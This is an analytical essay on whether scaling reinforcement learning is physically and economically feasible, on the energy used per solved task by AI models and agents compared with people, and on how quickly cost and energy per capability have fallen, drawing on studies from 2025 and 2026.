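
The factor of a million matters more than any of these corrections. The next table keeps the 150 gigawatt-hours and varies only that factor.

| Increase in compute for one GPT-sized gain | Electricity | One-gigawatt data centres running for a year |
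|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (Ord) | 150,000 terawatt-hours | 17,000 |
| 10,000 (Jacob, upper guess) | 1,500 terawatt-hours | 170 |
| 1,000 (Jacob, lower guess) | 150 terawatt-hours | 17 |

The first row is out of reach, but the last is within what large companies might build over several years. All three estimates assume 2025 chips and training methods, and improvements in either would lower them.

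*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay from November 2025, draws a much broader conclusion from the first row. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand and argues that more data and compute can't make up for how slowly AI learns. The first reason it gives is that "this is physically impossible", and it cites Ord's electricity figure as support.

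Ord's text doesn't support this. He estimates the compute needed for one GPT-sized gain by one method and calls it infeasible "in the foreseeable future", a judgment about budgets and power stations. He doesn't estimate how much reinforcement learning it would take to reach AGI. The essay itself says that the figure "is not about what it takes to get to AGI". It also says that users might not notice the gain, although Ord's million-fold increase is supposed to match a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under *How well does RL scale?*, he says his main claim is that compute will give a weaker boost unless a new method of scaling or a breakthrough appears.

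### The reply from Epoch AI

The most detailed reply comes from Denain of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), he first objects that Ord estimates slopes from a few points, on charts from which OpenAI removed the numbers. Ord's paper partly addresses this by reproducing a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers on the axis, but his evidence still comes from one company's models and mostly from one mathematics competition.

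Denain's second objection is that better training algorithms change the slope. He cites Khatri and colleagues, whose recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method, GRPO, on comparable tests. Those tests were at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100 and his factor of a million would become 1,000. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost.

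Denain's other argument concerns inference. Ord worries that companies can't pass on the cost of ever longer answers. Under *How well does RL scale?*, he gives the example of a subscriber who pays about a dollar a day and would have to pay about $1,000 a day for 1,000 times the inference. A commenter answers that models which complete longer tasks are worth more to their users. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes using more tokens on the same task from using more tokens because the task is larger and would also take a person longer.

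Denain adds that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. His example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. It used nearly nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

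He also concedes that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. He grants that harder tasks often need more steps, so people who want the newest abilities have to pay for long outputs. The fall in cost may also slow, he adds, because very small models may never become good agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

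The FrontierMath example therefore answers only part of Ord's argument. It shows that an expensive ability becomes cheaper within months, but how soon a system could reach AGI depends on what the next ability costs when it first appears, which the example doesn't address.

### How reinforcement learning scales in experiments

Public experiments on the slope use much smaller models than OpenAI's, but they report their compute. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs and found that an S-curve fitted better than a power law:

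R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. B was about 2 for their recipe, so the factor was about 4. For the factor to be 10,000, B would have to be about 0.3.

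This is much steeper than Ord's line, but it also levels off sooner. The recipe's success rate had a ceiling of 61 percent, beyond which more reinforcement learning of the same kind wouldn't help. But other changes raised the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

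Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage in starting with a better model, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each time they multiplied the pre-training data by a given factor, the slope of the gains from reinforcement learning rose by roughly the same amount. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. Ord's extrapolation keeps the slope fixed, so it may be too pessimistic if developers improve pre-training at the same time. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose as total compute grew, from 5 to 32 percent for one of the smallest chess models.

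Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far ahead such curves can predict. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-curve, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. Beyond that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The choice of curve already matters at twice the compute, so extrapolations to a million times the compute are very uncertain.

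Compute may not be the main limit either. Besides a way to check results, reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model can repeat thousands of times. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives this as one reason models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through the same online shop's checkout. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at the data company Scale AI who sees "some amount of generalization" to new tasks but also "fundamental limitations". These problems are good reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning alone will produce AGI, but more electricity would not solve them.

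### How much compute now goes into it

Estimates of how much compute has gone into reinforcement learning vary widely. In 2025 Epoch AI put the figure for DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20 percent of its pre-training. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 percent for a sister model, R1-Zero, measured in GPU-hours. By either estimate, reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold at least once with a much smaller proportional increase in total training compute.

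By 2026 some developers had used up that room. Cursor, which makes programming tools, said it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading laboratories are concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning and that this is producing major gains. Scale AI told Kantrowitz in February that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before, though that share counts projects, not computing operations.

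Epoch AI predicted that once the compute used for reinforcement learning caught up with that of the largest training runs, it would grow only as fast as theirs, about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 20 months and a million-fold increase ten years, if companies could keep up the pace for that long. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took about four months.

### Pre-training improves again

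Ord's argument gives so much weight to reinforcement learning and inference because he thought progress from scaling up pre-training had stalled. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord, notes that OpenAI scaled up pre-training a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because further training after pre-training brought better returns.

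In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which is more predictable than general text, so these values can't be compared with the floor of 1.69 nats in the 2022 law.

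Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* goes through the graph model by model. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly. OpenAI attributes the "steep acceleration in 2026" mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to AI's own contributions.

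Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. That could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and later models, but it wouldn't explain a drop that began two years later. OpenAI's test data are also limited. Still, pre-training probably did improve, given the drop across several successive models and the new results in mathematics.

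The graph is of little use for estimating the slope of reinforcement learning, since longer reasoning doesn't lower this loss. But if Shen and colleagues' results hold for large models, a better base model should also make reinforcement learning more productive.

### Forecasts for 2026 and after

Ord became slightly more optimistic over time. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected that ten times more reinforcement learning might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which easy gains would end. The November version allows for a second jump, from a hundredfold increase. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expected "a bit of slowdown this year" and appreciable slowing from 2027.

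The evidence supports his forecast that reinforcement learning would soon account for more than a small share of training compute, as it did for Cursor's model by spring 2026. The evidence also supports his view, which Denain accepts, that the newest abilities come with long outputs.

The slowdown he expected in 2026 didn't appear in the measures he discussed. METR's time horizons grew about twice as fast as in its 2025 study, and OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster than before. The time horizons are weak evidence against his prediction, because he had warned that they might keep rising since METR's tests largely ignore what a run costs. The pre-training results are stronger evidence, because he predicted a slowdown on the assumption that developers had no efficient way left to turn training compute into ability.

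His forecast for 2027 and later can't be judged yet. If pre-training keeps improving as it did in 2026, the slow gains from scaling up reinforcement learning will matter less than he expected. If pre-training stalls again, developers will have to rely on reinforcement learning, and the next tenfold increase in its compute will multiply the total cost of training by five or more.

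## Measuring the energy used per solved task

Energy per solved task is the electricity used for all attempts, in watt-hours (Wh), divided by the number of correct results. It therefore includes the electricity used for longer reasoning and for failed attempts. Published figures for the same kind of task can differ more than a hundredfold, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count different things.

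### What to count

Many researchers measure energy use only with the power sensors built into the GPUs, the chips that run the model. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server with two GPUs while it ran a coding agent. The server drew an average of 1,406 watts: 785 for the GPUs, 333 for the ordinary processors, 14 for the memory, and 274 for fans, power conversion and other parts. The GPU sensors alone would have missed 44 percent of the server's power use.

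A data centre also uses energy for cooling and for spare machines kept on for busy periods. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites Google's measurements of its own service, in which the total was about 1.7 times the energy used by the active AI chips. What researchers include can also change which machine appears more efficient. Yang and Armour found that a small desktop computer used 39 percent less energy than a workstation card when they counted only the desktop's GPU, but 3 percent more when they also counted its processor and memory.

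The number of requests a server handles at once often matters more. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same reading for many users. Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that a server writing for 32 users at once splits the energy of that reading 32 ways. When Yang and Armour ran models on one request at a time instead of keeping the server full, energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, because the server wrote tokens at about an eleventh of the speed while its power fell by only a third.

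Longer answers also use more energy per token. The working memory for each answer grows as the model writes, which leaves room for fewer users at once. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, the last tokens each took two to five times as much energy as the first.

Finally, someone has to check the answers. If a share p of attempts succeeds, then by a formula from Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*,

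energy per solved task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

At a success rate of 50 percent, the energy used per solved task includes the energy of one failed attempt, on average. This rises to three failed attempts at 25 percent and nineteen at 5 percent.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, uses 1 joule of GPU energy per token on a busy server, and is right 80 percent of the time. Each answer takes 10,000 joules, or 2.8 Wh, so each correct answer takes 2.8/0.8, or 3.5 Wh, on average. Each row of the table makes one more change to this example and keeps the changes from earlier rows.

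| Change | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.5 Wh |
| Count the whole data centre (1.7 times) | 5.9 Wh |
| Handle one request at a time (6.6 times) | 39 Wh |
| Write twice as many tokens (at least 2 times) | 78 Wh |
| Get 40 percent right instead of 80 (2 times) | 156 Wh |

The first three rows describe the same model giving the same answers, so a critic could quote 39 Wh and a company 3.5 Wh, and both would be correct for the conditions they measured.

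Energy per token can be a misleading guide to the energy used per solved task. Abkin and colleagues ran agents on two versions of the same model, one storing each parameter in 4 bits and the other in 8. The 4-bit version used 6 to 16 percent less energy per token on average. In one task, a database query about sales, both versions always succeeded, but the 4-bit version wrote 59 percent more tokens and used 29 percent more energy per completed task. In the worst case, it needed 3.5 times as much energy as the 8-bit version. Agents running on the 4-bit version made malformed requests to their tools, repeated tests that had already passed, and sometimes submitted wrong answers.

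### Energy per correct answer in 86 open models

Yang and Armour made the broadest of these measurements in October 2026. They tested 86 publicly downloadable models, with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, tool use and other skills. Many of the models can either reason at length or answer directly, so there were 134 combinations of model and setting. They ran the models on six kinds of hardware, from a gaming card to a server with eight GPUs, with a constant queue of requests. A program scored every answer. The energy figures cover only the GPUs.

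On the AIME mathematics competition, 29 combinations scored at least 80 percent. Among these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort used the least energy per correct answer, 1.5 Wh, and GLM-4.7 with reasoning switched on used the most, 50 Wh, or 33 times as much. The two ran on different hardware, which explains some of the gap. But when Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of hardware, energy use varied only from about half to about twice that of the reference card, so most of the gap probably comes from the models and how much text they generate.

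Higher scores didn't reliably come with higher energy use. Within every five-point band of AIME scores between 40 and 90 percent, the least efficient combination used 12 to 36 times as much energy per correct answer as the most efficient. Across all seven benchmarks, most combinations used several times more energy than another that scored at least as well. This weakens any argument that treats one reasoning model's energy use as the amount its ability requires, because another model may have the same ability and use a tenth of the energy.

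The highest scores took much more energy, though. On each of the three main kinds of hardware, a model that answered directly came within five points of the best score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Turning on a model's reasoning multiplied its energy use by 3.7 on average and raised its score by a median of 4.5 points. In 8 of 44 cases the score fell, often because the model reached its answer-length limit before finishing.

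The main tests allowed at most 32,000 tokens for an AIME answer. Raising that limit improved the scores of four models that could write more by 7 to 25 points on the 2026 competition, but they used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. In the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 Wh for each extra point and another used 239 Wh.

Dividing energy use by the number of correct answers can make reasoning look wasteful even when it greatly improves accuracy. If reasoning takes 3.7 times the energy, it lowers the energy per correct answer only if the model gets more than 3.7 times as many answers right. A model that already gets more than 27 percent right can't improve that much, so reasoning will always raise its energy per correct answer, even if it takes accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. The measure also counts an easy problem the same as one that only the reasoning version can solve. Yang and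 Armour report scores and energy separately because a ratio can favour a model that uses little energy but is usually wrong. A comparison of the energy needed for human-level work should first fix the difficulty of the task and the required reliability.

### Why reasoning uses so much

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports energy measurements of 46 text, image and video models in 1,858 configurations. Language models reasoning through problems used 25 times as much GPU energy per answer as those in ordinary conversation, though they wrote only ten times as many tokens.

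Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules (0.03 Wh) for a conversational answer and 2,192 joules (0.6 Wh) for a reasoned one, about 23 times as much. The increase is the product of two factors: the reasoned answers were 11 times as long, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy. The energy per token rose because the longer answers took up so much memory that the GPU could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512.

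Chung and colleagues found that running one model on two GPUs could take less energy than running it on one, because the extra memory let it handle 2,048 requests at once instead of 64. A model's design also affects energy use. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a fraction of the network. One such model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, used 3.6 times less energy per token than a conventional model of about the same size.

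*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with other models of similar size on German administrative tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them.

| Reasoning model | Compared with | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma2 2B | 14.3 times |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | Gemma3 27B | 3.7 times |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 1.7 times |

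The energy penalty for reasoning shrinks as the models get bigger, and Dalerci and colleagues suggest that larger reasoning models use a smaller share of their output for reasoning. But three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. The energy figures are also estimates from the EcoLogits calculator. Yang and Armour's comparison is stronger evidence because they measured the energy use of the same model with reasoning on and off.

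Making a small model reason can be a poor way to save energy. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, found that step-by-step reasoning multiplied the energy use of an old model with 1 billion parameters by 120 to 150. A model with 8 billion parameters that answered directly was more accurate and used only 35 to 65 percent more energy than the small one did without reasoning. The multiple is so large partly because, without reasoning, the small model answered a multiple-choice question by writing a single letter.

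### Microsoft's estimate for a commercial service

Companies rarely publish the energy use of their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate it. In June 2026 Microsoft estimated that a typical query to some of the largest models uses 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, enough to run a PC for 15 to 60 seconds. The range comes from *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, which gives a median of 0.31 Wh. This is close to the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for its median text prompt.

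Oviedo and colleagues calculated the median energy per query from a server's power, the number of tokens it generates per second and the data centre's overhead, assuming a busy and well-run service. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* gives the length of a typical answer as 300 tokens. For a long reasoned answer of 5,000 tokens, the median rises to 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. If one answer in ten is that long, total energy use more than doubles.

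The figure for long answers may be too low. It implies about a quarter less energy per token written than for short answers, whereas Chung and colleagues measured about twice as much per token when Qwen 3 32B reasoned. Different assumptions about the service can also produce far higher numbers. Dalerci and colleagues estimate 40.6 Wh per query for DeepSeek R1, one of the three models on which Microsoft based its estimates of 0.31 and 3.91 Wh. None of these estimates accounts for whether the answer was right.

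### Agents that work for hours

An agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call includes the history of the work so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the median request from the coding agent contained 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 new tokens. The server had already processed about 93 percent of that context and saved the results. Reusing saved results takes much less energy than processing the context again, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less, and this is the largest uncertainty in estimates for commercial agents.

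Researchers can measure the energy an agent uses when it runs on their own machines. Luo and colleagues gave an agent 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and measured 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, per task. At 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes of work. The server ran only the agent, and used 63 times as much energy per token as it did when answering many users' questions. Luo and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent solved. Unless it solved all 50, the energy per solved task was higher than 830 Wh.

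*AgentStop* (2026) reports a far lower figure from the same benchmark. An agent on a consumer device used about 3 Wh per failed attempt and solved 18.8 percent of the tasks. Its model had 30 billion parameters, slightly more than the 27 billion in Luo and colleagues' model, but used only 3 billion of them per token. By Abkin and colleagues' formula, failed attempts added 3 × 0.812/0.188, or about 13 Wh, to the energy used per solved task. That is several times the energy of a single attempt, but the total was still a small fraction of 830 Wh. The two averages don't account for task difficulty, and Luo and colleagues' agent may have solved harder tasks.

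Energy per solved task is undefined for an agent that solves nothing. In *SWEnergy* (2025), one combination of agent and small model averaged 216 kilojoules (60 Wh) and resolved no tasks. Using an agent where a single model call would do also wastes energy. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) compares the two methods in 41 cases. In 40 of them, the agent would have used more energy per solved task than the single call even if it had solved every problem.

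For the leading commercial models, the best available figures come from users who recorded their own token use. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 Wh for a median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 1,300 Wh for a working day in which two or three agents ran at once for several hours. To convert tokens to energy, Couch started from Epoch AI's estimates for an older OpenAI model and assumed that Anthropic's prices for different kinds of token reflect the energy each kind uses. As a check, he applied the result to Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year and found that running the company's models would take 85 megawatts, close to a separate rough estimate of more than 80.

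Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who used agents for large data analyses, got higher figures from eight weeks of logs. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates his use at about 600 Wh for a median session, 3,000 Wh for an average day and 11,000 Wh for the heaviest day. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and about 96 percent of the tokens were saved context that the model reprocessed. His daily average could be from 1,200 to 5,900 Wh, depending on the method and the energy assumed for reprocessing.

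The two users' median sessions differ 15-fold in energy use, mainly because Hausfather's involved many more calls and about 17 times as many tokens. A session is therefore too vague a unit for comparing an agent's work with a person's, unless both finish the same task.

### A person and an agent on the same task

Coveney and Succi put the power of AI at a hundred million times the brain's 20 watts. Much of that ratio comes from comparing a system that serves many users with a single brain. If a two-gigawatt installation is serving ten million people at a given moment, it uses 200 watts per person, ten times the power of a brain.

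People and models can be compared by the energy they use per correct answer in competition mathematics. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems. In that time, a brain uses 60 Wh, and a whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 300 Wh. A contestant who solves ten problems therefore uses 6 Wh per correct answer counting only the brain, or 30 Wh counting the whole body. The open models that scored above 80 percent used 1.5 to 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, or about 2.6 to 85 Wh when multiplied by Google's factor of 1.7 to include the rest of the data centre. On this narrow task, the most efficient of these models uses less than half as much energy as the brain alone, and the least efficient uses 14 times as much as the brain.

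Energy use is harder to compare for ordinary work, because the brain is only part of what a person needs to do it. The next table gives rough figures for one hour of office work, based on round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Energy per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | 20 Wh |
| Rest of the body | 100 watts in all, or about 2,100 kilocalories a day | 80 Wh |
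| Computer | A 50-watt laptop | 50 Wh |
| Office | 10 square metres at 150 kilowatt-hours each per year, over 1,800 working hours | 830 Wh |
| Upbringing | Food for 22 years at 100 watts, spread over 40 years of work | 270 Wh |
| Total | | 1,250 Wh |

Suppose an agent attempts the same hour-long task, and each attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, uses as much energy as one of the sessions or tasks above. The energy per solved task is then the energy of one attempt divided by the success rate.

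| Energy of one attempt | 80% success | 50% success | 25% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 Wh (Couch) | 51 Wh | 82 Wh | 164 Wh |
| 600 Wh (The Climate Brink) | 750 Wh | 1,200 Wh | 2,400 Wh |
| 830 Wh (Luo and colleagues) | 1,040 Wh | 1,660 Wh | 3,320 Wh |

At 50 percent success, the agent uses 4 to 83 times as much energy as the brain and 0.8 to 17 times as much as the body. It uses 7 to 133 percent of the person's total of 1,250 Wh, which includes the office, so it may use less energy than the person. The critics are right that brains are very energy-efficient, but for a finished task the difference between the brain and the agent is closer to a factor of ten or a hundred than to a hundred million.

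Several things could change these numbers. The sessions don't correspond to tasks of exactly one hour. People fail at tasks too, which would raise their energy per finished task as it does for the agent. Someone also has to check which of the agent's attempts failed. If this takes a person ten minutes per attempt, two attempts add 20 minutes, or about 420 Wh on the full count, which is about five times the 82 Wh that an agent like Couch's would use itself. The table also mixes food, heat and electricity, although producing a watt-hour of electricity or food can take several watt-hours of fuel.

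The energy spent on learning is even harder to compare. Training Grok 4 used something like 150 gigawatt-hours, as calculated above from Ord's figures. Spread over a billion finished tasks, that adds 150 Wh to each, and over ten billion tasks it adds 15 Wh. Outsiders don't know how many tasks a model finishes before its developer replaces it, or how much energy went into failed experiments. The training figure also leaves out the energy used by the millions of people who wrote the text the model learned from.

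The human figure is equally disputable. The 270 Wh for upbringing covers only food. Counting everything a child in a rich country uses, perhaps 5 kilowatts for heating, transport, goods and schools, would raise it to about 13,000 Wh per hour of work. The choice of what to count can make either people or AI look wasteful. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI emitted up to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than human writers. That figure measures carbon, not energy, and the page may still need checking and rewriting. People also keep eating and heating their homes after an agent takes over a task, so the agent's electricity mostly adds to society's energy use.

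The brain shows that 20 watts is physically enough for human-level thought, which counts against any claim that such thought must take gigawatts. It doesn't show how to build an equally efficient machine or how long that would take. The energy use of today's agents is an equally poor guide to the needs of AGI, because it is measured on tasks they can already finish. Energy per solved task is undefined for a task that no agent has ever completed, because the number of correct results is zero.

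## Measuring how fast energy and cost per capability fall

The error-and-energy objection depends on the assumption that efficiency will improve too slowly. To test this, researchers choose a level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on an exam, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost over time, and the slope shows how fast the cost of reaching that level falls.

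The fall can be measured in the price, compute or energy needed to reach a given capability. Prices are the easiest to find, but a company can halve its price to match a rival's and still use as much electricity as before. Energy use falls only if the model needs fewer operations or the hardware does more of them per joule.

### Prices

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks. One series starts with GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

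| Date | Cheapest model so far with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted line is steeper, at 40-fold a year, because it starts above the first price and ends below the last.

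Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. The 900-fold rate seems to be for GPT-4o's score on the same science test. That trend line is fitted to only four models released within seven months, during which the fitted price fell about 53-fold. The price would fall 900-fold in a year only if it kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

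A price per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model with cheap tokens may generate far more of them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a customer would have little reason to choose the later model.

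| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, open models only | Open models, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

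The programming result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. The rates also depend on which models are included, dropping to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold a year when all of them are. Within the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

Costs have also fallen much faster on programming tasks. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025, or about 64-fold a year. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023, and a later open model matched its score for about a seventh of a cent. The starting date probably explains part of the difference from Gundlach and colleagues' results, because the WeirdML series begins in 2023 and includes the first steep cuts from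 GPT-4's very high price, which their series omits.

Epoch AI now uses a more cautious figure of very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It says its 2025 study isn't ideal evidence because the study doesn't account for reasoning models.

### From prices to operations and energy

Gundlach and colleagues used open models to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. On the mathematics test, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open ones, which they attribute to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the rate for open models by the yearly fall in the cost of computing hardware, which they put at 30 percent, and estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency were about 3-fold a year.

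According to a newer figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Using this figure instead still gives a result of about 3-fold.

Energy per operation falls at its own rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures operations per joule on the best chips. Combining that 40 percent with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate gives

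3 × 1.4 = 4.2

so the energy needed for a fixed score may have fallen about 4-fold a year. The confidence interval for the science test would allow anything from 2-fold to 9-fold. The calculation also assumes that operators of open models didn't cut their own margins. If they did, the true fall was slower.

The training compute needed to reach a given capability may have fallen faster. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* identifies the model trained with the least compute at each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year across the levels, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold a year. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found a 3-fold fall per year.

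The individual levels gave rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter argued that such scattered results made the method unreliable. The commenter first suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high average. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still objected that later models are more likely to reason at length. Reasoning reduces the training compute needed for a score partly by adding compute to every answer. The two disagreed less than it seemed. The author expected a 20-fold rate for the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold, and the commenter's forecast for one high score implied about 13-fold.

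The post measures what its author calls catch-up, meaning how cheaply a developer can reproduce an ability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than going first because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The first developer to reach AGI would have no stronger model to copy, so the slower rate of about 3-fold may be the better guide for assessing the objection.

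### Google's measurements

Measurements of electricity avoid the problem of profit margins. The best known come from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They recorded the power of the servers behind the Gemini app, added the energy of idle spare machines and of cooling, and divided by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

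| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |

Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The study leaves out training, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

Google also states that median energy use fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The 33-fold fall is the largest that any AI company has reported from its own service, and people often quote it as the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

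Elsworth and colleagues compared the typical prompt of one year with that of the next without holding prompt difficulty or answer quality constant, so the fall they measured isn't a fixed-capability rate. If the answers improved, as they probably did, the fall for a given quality was even larger.

Google's method of calculating the median can exaggerate the fall in energy use. It ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a company has a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.24 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49 to 51 percent and the number of prompts stays the same, the median falls 33-fold, but total energy falls by only 4 percent. Google doesn't publish each model's share of prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its reported 33-fold fall came from such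 a shift.

The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice a much-cited 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for GPT-3.5. A service that starts out unusually wasteful can improve quickly once, but then has less room to improve further.

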